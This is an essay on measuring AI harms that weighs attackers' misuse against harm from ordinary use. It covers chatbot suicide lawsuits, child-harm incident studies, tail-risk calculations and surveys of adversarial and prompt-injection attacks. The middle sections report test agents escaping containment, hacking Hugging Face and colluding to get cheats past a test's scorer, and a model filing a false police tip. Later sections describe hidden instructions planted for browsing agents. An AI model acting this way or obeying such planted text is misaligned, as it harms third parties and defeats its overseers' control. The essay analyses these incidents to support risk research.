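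The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 counts as harm from an attacker. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of the injured and dead have filed seven federal suits, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities. OpenAI may have been negligent, but the shooter intended the harm. A database that groups these suits with the suicide cases because the defendant and product are the same would count an attacker's victims as harmed by ordinary use.

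### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had some 800 million weekly users, so these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

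Small detection errors can distort the estimates because so few users show signs of suicidal intent. If the detection software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, 800,000 of the people counted would be false alarms, two-thirds of the reported total. The software will also miss people who hide their intentions.

More importantly, these figures measure exposure, meaning how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT. Most of those people may well have been in crisis before they opened it, and some probably got useful advice. Even Mengesha and colleagues' figure of 4 million conversations for 2025 counts bad replies, and nobody knows how many of those led to an injury or a death.

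The lawsuits can't settle the matter either, because they would look much the same whether ChatGPT slightly raised or slightly lowered the risk of suicide. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. Among 800 million people with that average risk, roughly 72,000 would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and many of them would leave behind conversations with it. If ChatGPT raised that risk by 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, far more than all the suits allege, and if it lowered the risk by 1 per cent, it would prevent about 720 deaths. The people it saved would not appear in any database.

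Like Waymo's cars, chatbots could cause real harm and still prevent more than they cause. But no one has made a comparison for chatbots like the one insurance researchers made for robotaxis, so no one can say whether they do. The transcripts are better evidence about individual cases. Where a chatbot praised a user's decision to die, it is reasonable to think the chatbot contributed, even if the user was already ill.

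### A study of children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) is the best attempt to sort AI harms to one group, children, by cause. Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had harmed, or could credibly have harmed, someone under 18. Two researchers coded the incidents by hand and then settled their disagreements. They gave each incident one main failure, the one most directly tied to the harm.

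| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Largest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that breaks norms about safety, age or consent (398); breach of rules (227); over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128); made-up output (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private data |

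Three cases show how the researchers coded incidents. Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nudes of girls at their school, which the researchers coded as malicious use. A 14-year-old American killed himself after months of talking to a character on the companion service Character.AI, which they coded as over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. At a high school near Baltimore, armed police handcuffed a pupil after a weapons detector flagged a bag of crisps as a gun. They coded this as unreliable performance, although they note that a person could have checked the image before anyone sent armed officers.

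Both sides of the dispute can find support in the table. Deployment and governance failures are more than twice as common as misuse, which favours the ordinary-use view. But misuse is one and a half times as common as defects in the models, so someone who equates ordinary harm mainly with technical error would see bad actors as the bigger problem. The study's main practical point is that testing a model by itself would miss most of the reported harm, because a model can pass its tests and still be used in an app that gives children a romantic companion.

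That finding depends partly on definitions. The model produces a companion chatbot's human-like manner, so the 146 cases of over-reliance or human-like design could be counted as model behaviour. Model failures would then number 342 and outnumber misuse cases. Similarly, Snap put a chatbot in an app popular with teenagers, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues attributed this to the setting, but Hoffmann's broad category of AI failure could probably have covered it. This difference may be one reason that AI failure makes up 45 per cent of her sample while model behaviour makes up only 15 per cent of theirs.

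The classification of sexual images matters even more. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the collection, yet malicious use is listed as the main failure in only 100 of them. The main failure is a breach of norms in 138 and a breach of rules in 78. But sexual images of children are usually made because someone wants them. If all 447 incidents were classed as malicious use, its share would rise from 17 per cent to 43 per cent. That would be an overcount, because some of these cases concern companies with weak safeguards and others involve apps built to make nudes, which is harm by design. Still, the increase shows how much of the apparent lead for deployment failures could come from blaming the company that left a tool open rather than the person who used it.

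The researchers compared their codes on 150 incidents before settling their disagreements. Their agreement on the main failure, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. By convention, this is just enough for tentative conclusions, and firm ones require more than 0.80. The coders disagreed most over whether a use was malicious or merely improper, which matters a great deal here, and over the much less relevant question of whether something broke a norm or a rule. The study also relies largely on the news, because 86 per cent of its incidents come from the OECD's automated monitor, which draws on news reports.

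### Quiet harms and powerful models

Hoffmann thinks that relying on news reports makes misuse look more common relative to quieter harms. Journalists write about what attracts attention, which in recent years has meant deepfakes and other abuse of generative AI. A slow police response or an unpredictable shift schedule attracts less interest, so integration harm is probably under-recorded.

Her own examples support this. Chicago introduced its gunfire sensors in 2016, but the evaluation that linked them to slower emergency responses appeared only in 2024. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, covering more than 18,000 people, showed that the COMPAS risk score wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. No single defendant could have discovered that from his own case, whereas a fake video of a celebrity is public from the start.

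Attention also varies a lot among recorded incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found between 1 and 58 reports for each. Only 48 incidents had a recorded official response. Many incidents at large technology companies got little or no formal response, while those with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to provoke the strongest demands for new laws. This fits Hoffmann's account, but it can't show how many quiet harms are missing from the database, which contains only incidents that someone submitted. Victims of fraud and sexual abuse often keep silent as well, so some harm from attackers is also missing.

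Hoffmann also argues that the harm so far is only weakly related to how capable a model is. Many of her cases involve systems that do one job, such as scheduling shifts or ranking search results, and she thinks the way people design, test and deploy a system matters more than its capability. Rules that apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power would not cover these cases. Her evidence is a range of examples, not a measured correlation, but the examples are convincing. Robodebt, for instance, needed only simple arithmetic and affected hundreds of thousands of people.

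One objection is that recent misuse depends on what newer systems can do. In a fraud reported in February 2024, a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video conference in which all the colleagues were fake. Criminals could not have staged that meeting with the tools of 2016. The same is true of the cyberattacks listed for 2026 in which AI did part of the work itself, since the list contains no such attacks from before 2025. If misuse keeps growing as models improve, the weak relationship in the historical record could become strong.

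Hoffmann partly anticipates this. She notes that incidents involving pornographic fakes surged once "nudify" apps and video generators became widely available, but that image generators had existed since about 2017. In her view, access changed more than capability. That is plausible for still images but less convincing for live video or automated hacking, where the technology had to improve before anyone could offer access to it.

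Newer capabilities have also created new harm from ordinary use. The customer-service bots of ten years ago could hardly have kept a lonely teenager talking for months, and the first widely reported suicide linked to a modern chatbot was in 2023. So the reply shows that Hoffmann's finding is a poor guide to the trend, but it doesn't show that attackers will gain the most from better models.

### Harms that never become incidents

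Some harms have no date, no single victim and no event for a journalist to report. Hoffmann leaves several of them out of her analysis for this reason, including the effects of AI's energy use, of pupils' reliance on AI for schoolwork, and of AI companions on human relationships. Jiao and colleagues add growing emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, which they think are under-counted because they build up in private.

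Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. Of those users, 80 per cent spent more time with their friends than with the AI, and 6 per cent spent more time with the AI. The survey can't show whether the AI replaced time with friends or filled time that teenagers already spent alone. For an isolated teenager, the latter might even be a benefit.

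There is less evidence on lost skills. Studies of adults suggest that people who hand a task to a machine may get worse at it. Williams and Scurrell fear a greater effect on people who have not yet learned the task, such as a junior lawyer who never learns to find a precedent without help. They acknowledge that nobody has documented this systematically in young workers. Tests before release can't show whether this happens, because the harm would build up over months of use, even if each answer were good.

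Most of these harms would count as harm from ordinary use, and would raise ordinary use's share of the total if they are as serious as the researchers fear. Misuse can do slow damage too. People who have seen enough fake videos may start to doubt real ones, and incident databases don't record that either.

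## The view that past shares say little about the worst harms

Unlike slow harms, a catastrophe would certainly be recorded in the incident databases. None has happened yet, but some researchers think the possibility of one matters more than everything recorded so far. In their view, comparing the harm from attackers with the harm from ordinary use describes small, frequent events and is a poor guide to where most future harm will come from.

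*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, argues that an improbable event can be as worrying as a likely one if it would do enough damage, even though people tend to dismiss it as unrealistic. The paper focuses on loss of human control over advanced AI because many AI researchers think it could end in human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that nobody could learn from such a failure afterwards, so waiting for a record of it makes no sense.

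A milder version of the view doesn't depend on extinction. Perrier (2025) notes in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* that rare extreme events account for most of the total risk in a heavy-tailed distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), reports early signs of this. Incidents per unit of use seem to be falling, while the largest loss a single incident can cause seems to be rising. If the tail becomes heavy enough, an insurer can't protect itself by selling more policies, because one loss could exceed the premiums from all of them.

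Bengio also chairs an international panel whose latest assessment is more cautious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that some risks of general-purpose AI already have documented harms, while others are uncertain but could be severe. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which leaves out many of the systems in the incident databases, such as benefits algorithms.

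### A worked example

Suppose that ordinary incidents cost a society 1,000 units a year, and that each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event costing 10 million units. The expected loss from the rare event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens, a standard formula that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies to the worst AI risks:

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 units a year.

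The total expected loss is 11,000 units, and the rare event makes up 91 per cent of it. But the chance that ten years pass without the event is 0.999¹⁰, or 99 per cent, and a researcher relying on such a ten-year record would put the event's share at zero. In the other 1 per cent of cases, a single event would make the average yearly loss look about 90 times its true value.

The result depends heavily on the assumed probability.

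| Yearly chance of the event | Expected loss from it per year | Its share of all expected loss | Chance that a ten-year record contains no such event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% | 99.999% |

The record hardly helps anyone choose between these rows. Ten years without a worst-case harm are only about 1.1 times as likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000,000 as if it is 1 in 100. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten such years rule out only yearly chances above about 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such years, and AI would change during that time.

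The size of the loss is uncertain too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats catastrophic loss as a random number of events, each with a loss of random size. In its simplest case the sizes follow an exponential distribution, under which about 1 event in 22,000 causes a loss at least ten times the average. Under a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, about 1 event in 160 does. Anyone using the model has to specify the distribution of loss sizes first, and there are no past losses to estimate it from for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

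### The rare event need not be an attack

People sometimes use this argument to support the misuse view, usually citing an engineered pandemic. But the argument applies equally if the rare event is an accident. Suppose attackers cause 40 per cent of the ordinary losses in the example, or 400 units a year. If the rare event is an attack, attackers account for 95 per cent of all expected loss. If it is an accident, they account for 4 per cent. In both cases, a ten-year record would most likely show attackers causing 40 per cent of losses.

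*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists four sources of risk: malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. Only malicious use clearly involves attackers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how six kinds of catastrophe could happen, where a catastrophe might mean several million deaths. Two of the six, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, mainly involve attackers. The other four are sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental catastrophe and geopolitical catastrophe. These lists show what researchers can imagine happening, but the number of entries that involve attackers is no evidence of how likely a catastrophe is to come from attackers or from other causes.

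Loss of control is hard to classify as harm from attackers or harm from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues put it under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Until recently the choice hardly mattered, because there were few real cases.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Anyone classifying the event that day would have had good reason to call it misuse.

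Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking ability, and the models had left the test environment to look for the test answers in Hugging Face's data. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI apparently learned of it only after Hugging Face's announcement.

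OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI systems, to assess what the models had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved in unsanctioned activity, and that agents worked together for days to get the test's scoring system to accept cheats. California's attorney general alleges in a complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

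Hugging Face bore most of the harm. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, and Forlini reports that a customer of the computing company Modal Labs was affected. OpenAI's research systems were compromised as well. Nobody was physically hurt, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public.

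The OECD's monitor classifies the affair inconsistently. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the break-in to a malfunction and lists it as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry from September that also covers Hugging Face, gives the cause as "malfunction and misuse". A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers related failures and lists them as a hazard, on the grounds that they had not yet done direct harm. The volunteers' database has one entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, which names OpenAI as developer, deployer and one of the two harmed parties.

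Under Hoffmann's definitions, the break-in falls under AI failure or failed human oversight, which both count as ordinary use. Nobody had tampered with the models or told them to break into Hugging Face, so it was neither an attack on an AI system nor misuse. The label is defensible but odd, because it groups the break-in with a chatbot's invented court rulings, even though Hugging Face needed the same defences against it as against criminals. "Failure" also suggests a system that can't do its task well, which doesn't describe agents that were, if anything, too good at theirs.

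It seems better to report harm from AI systems acting against their instructions as a separate class, like harm by design. The class is still so small that separating it would hardly change any of the shares calculated so far. But if the rare catastrophe in the worked example were one of these events, almost all expected loss would belong to a class that the comparison of attackers with ordinary use does not show separately.

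California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, concerns OpenAI's conduct. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. If a court agrees, OpenAI was at least negligent, and perhaps reckless. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). That may be true, but the other labs may be careless too.

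### Claude on real websites

Other companies have had milder cases. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that the company's model Claude had submitted a form it should not have and had worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

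In one case, Claude was asked to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost three months later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A person who knowingly did this would be a petty attacker, but here no person meant to mislead the police. The AI Incident Database's rules would probably classify the case as a near harm, since a filter outside the AI system stopped the tip.

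Anthropic's more serious cases came earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Human error therefore explains more of the harm than it does in OpenAI's case, where the agents got past controls meant to isolate them. News stories about "rogue AI" tend to group the two companies' cases together.

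### Evidence about events that have not happened

Critics of the rare-event argument object that it can justify any priority. Someone who can't defend a 1 in 1,000 chance can claim 1 in 1,000,000, make the imagined loss a thousand times larger, and still arrive at 91 per cent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) partly supports the critics. It finds that catastrophic AI risks have little precedent and that researchers dispute both the scenarios and the numbers, which makes analyses of these risks hard to use to decide which safety measures should come first.

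One remedy is the fault tree, a method borrowed from nuclear engineering in which analysts start from a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all four is then 1 in 10,000, and the catastrophe accounts for 50 per cent of expected loss in the worked example. If each step has a 2 in 10 chance instead, the chance of all four is 1 in 625 and the catastrophe accounts for 94 per cent. The uncertainty remains, but people have to specify which step they disagree about, and can then look for evidence on it.

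Near misses are one source of such evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, health care and heavy industry record near misses as well as accidents and look for the root causes of both. In 2026, agents left a test environment, worked together and broke into another company before their developer noticed. These events show that some early steps towards loss of control can happen, steps that a sceptic could have called far-fetched in 2024. They can't show how often the later steps would follow.

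The number of near misses without a catastrophe is not very reassuring either. According to the complaint that Xinhua describes, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, of which it had disclosed 27. None was a catastrophe. By the rule of three, 80 incidents without a catastrophe are still compatible with a chance of nearly 4 per cent that each such incident becomes one. At that rate, the next 80 would almost certainly include a catastrophe. The true chance is probably far lower, but we can only infer that from what the agents were able and inclined to do.

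Rates of near misses also depend on where people look. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on hacking tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found the four known cases of unauthorised access, or roughly one per 120 million, and nothing else as severe.

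The two rates differ mainly because the exposure differs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. The two searches also used different thresholds, since an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in. Searches can also miss cases, as Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

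Judging how close an event came to serious harm requires some guesswork about what would have happened otherwise. KRDO reported that the institute's tests included more severe deception of a real person than it had seen before, though there was no evidence of real-world harm. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such events to ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A near miss that stayed small only by luck should raise estimates of the risk much more than one in which the agent would have stopped by itself.

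Capability tests can provide evidence about a risk before any harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests help estimate one step of a fault tree, but not how many people would try or whether they could get the materials. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing may miss a dangerous capability. The Hugging Face break-in began as a capability test and left little doubt that the models could hack a real company.

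**Expert forecasts** cover the steps that near misses and tests cannot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks, and on average they gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Weapons and cyberattacks hardly appear in the AI Incident Database, so if the experts are right, the database largely misses one of the worst dangers, as the third view implies.

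The study describes these figures as beliefs, not measured frequencies. "Catastrophic" also covers several kinds of harm, including economic loss and the disruption of institutions, so a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is not necessarily a 10 per cent chance of mass death.

Still, the forecast probabilities are high enough to test. If each of the 18 risks has a 10 per cent chance, we should expect 1.8 catastrophes on average by late 2030. The chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but it could be much lower if the same few events would cause several of them at once. If 2030 ends without any catastrophe by the study's definition, that would be a fairly good reason to trust the panel less. A forecast that a single event has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year can't be checked this way within anyone's lifetime.

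## How often AI systems themselves are attacked

People disagree about everyday harm partly because the word "attacker" covers both people who misuse a working AI system and people who manipulate one. Much AI security research deals only with manipulation. Someone using that narrower meaning can read the same records and conclude that attackers do very little harm. For example, among the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues coded, malicious use contributed to 198 and adversarial prompting to 19.

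### Cheaper ways to fool a classifier

Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for people to see. Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example. By 2018, well over fifty papers had studied defences against these examples under much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image *x* with the true label *y* and looks for the change *δ*, no larger than a fixed limit *ε*, that makes the classifier's error *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) as large as possible.

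Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real attacker who would have to keep the change invisible and found no compelling example. Papers often imagined someone subtly altering a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. That person could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Makers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over.

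Gilmer and colleagues recognized that people attack classifiers. Spammers and malware authors had been evading them for years, and people who illegally stream boxing matches crop or refilm the picture to get past copyright filters. These changes are large and obvious because viewers tolerate them.

Attacks on AI systems may be among the most common events involving AI, if every spam message that gets past a learned filter counts as one. But little of the damage would pass the "but-for" test, because a phishing email that fools the filter would also have arrived if there were no filter. Manipulating a system that can reset passwords or send money, however, can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened.

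Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and many laboratory attacks rely on calculating it. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

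This is better evidence than an empty database because the researchers examined attempts directly instead of waiting for reports. But they saw only pages that had left the detector unsure, so they would have missed any adversarial example good enough to make it confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove no attacker uses gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever method gets them what they want for the least time and money. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries made to the model, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to finish and the winning team the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on attacks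 against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network-intrusion detector. It cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds no independent confirmation.

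### Two real cases among 191

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers found them using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, along with their own keyword search. Two researchers independently read each report and noted the tactics involved, and a case could involve several. Some tactics exploit what a system can do, such as imitating a voice. Others compromise the system itself, for example by getting round its safeguards or corrupting its training data.

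Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting an AI system's capabilities. Most of the rest were research demonstrations, so including them overstates how often AI systems were really attacked. The breakdown by goal lists 249 uses of a tactic, of which 30 were attempts to compromise a system. Research accounted for 28 of those 30. Without research, the list has 212 uses, and two of them, or just under 1 per cent, were attempts to compromise a system.

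This sample arguably included no malicious attack on a generative AI system, since neither of the two looks much like a crime. One was a tool that lets artists add invisible changes to their pictures to spoil any model that trains on them without permission. The other was a chatbot that gave users uncensored output.

The sample excluded accidents, so it can't be used to compare attackers with ordinary use. It probably also misses attacks that were one step in a larger crime. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into bypassing its safeguards and writing phishing emails, any news story will be about the phishing, and the reporter may never learn that the chatbot was manipulated. Marchal and colleagues warn that such manipulation may be happening without publicity.

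### What practitioners have seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning instead of relying on news reports. Twenty-four of them (17.3 per cent) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. When the researchers asked what had happened, most of the descriptions were vague or about something else.

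| What the 24 practitioners described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning itself | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| No usable detail | 9 |

Even the five cases are uncertain. Two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. So insiders can struggle to recognise an attack too, and public crash records have no field for one. The most detailed reply described workers at a partner company who labelled training data and who stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

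Leaving out the two vehicle cases gives 3 of 139, or 2 per cent. Adding all nine replies that gave no detail to the original five gives 14, or 10 per cent. The true figure for the industry could be outside that range, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online groups.

People who have never seen an attack may have had no way to detect one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Their security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on these systems. Monitoring has probably improved since then, but the interviews date from about the same period as the survey.

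Some sources give far higher numbers. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks based on MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI. Not all entries in such catalogues are malicious. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mainly from ATLAS, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, sometimes against systems in use. News coverage also mixes demonstrations with crimes. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four attacks on AI agents, all by research teams.

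### The experts' first risk and the data's twelfth

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection, which is getting a model to follow instructions slipped into its input, ranks first. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the experts' ranking with recorded incidents while the list published in August 2026 was being prepared. Both help lead the OWASP list, so they were testing their own project.

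The researchers gathered 7,714 records. Three language models sorted each record into one of 20 risks or marked it as out of scope, and 6,639 records received a usable label. A statistical model then corrected the counts for labelling errors. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with one based on the votes of about 29 practitioners. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 and a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Both put leaks of sensitive information near the top, but they differed widely on five risks.

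| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in the data | 90 per cent interval for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Corrupting an AI system's lasting memory | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Exploiting an AI system's connections to other tools | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Use of a language model as a weapon | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

The experts ranked the three attacks on AI systems higher than they rank in the data, and ranked false output and misuse lower. This fits what Marchal and colleagues found. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers defend against prompt injection so actively that few attacks succeed, and that attacks on memory and tools are too new for many to have been recorded.

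But most of the "incidents" are records of software flaws, not harmful events. About 95 per cent of the labelled records (6,297) come from public flaw databases, and only 342 come from AIAAIC. A flaw database adds an entry when somebody finds a weakness, no matter how many people have exploited it, if any. Prompt injection may rank low simply because it is a general weakness of language models, which needn't get a new entry for every product. The data therefore can't show whether defences are working or how often attackers try.

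The models marked 2,394 records, or 36 per cent, as out of scope. Most of these can't be real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools, though Lambros and Wilson describe them that way. At least 2,052 must come from the flaw databases, where nobody reports biased hiring. The search terms probably brought in a lot of software that merely mentions AI.

The labels are also unreliable. A single reviewer checked 1,200 records by hand and overruled the models' consensus on 553. The classifier that produced the ranking never used the out-of-scope option, so it assigned a risk category even to the roughly 38 per cent of checked records that fit none. The study is good evidence that experts' worries differ from public records, but weak evidence that attacks on language models are rare.

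### Instructions planted for AI agents

An AI agent that reads web pages or email can mistake text written by a stranger for an instruction from its user. Such text is often public, so researchers can look for attempted attacks without waiting for victims to report them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, checked the matches, and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. Targeted searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

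| Apparent purpose (an instruction can have several) | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source, person or website | 1,521 |
| Stealing information | 13 |

Website operators had put about four-fifths of the instructions found in the web archive on their own sites. Many seem aimed at companies that copy pages in bulk, so the operators may see them as self-defence. The 13 attempts to steal information make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

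Most attempts would also fail. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models followed the planted instruction up to 8 per cent of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure. But the models only had to summarise pages, so the tests don't show how much damage an agent with access to a bank account might do.

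Google ran a similar scan and discarded many pages that only discussed prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, the genuine finds included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that a few instructions tried to make an AI send out private data, but that Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks. Attackers' own use of AI had gone much further by May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described them as moving towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

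Planted instructions may be catching up. The number of malicious ones Google found rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev. In July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). By August criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

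On 22 October, the company Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud that targeted both people and AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that sent financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000. To a human reader, the emails looked like an ordinary scam with a discount about to expire, but they also contained a hidden instruction that an AI agent could read.

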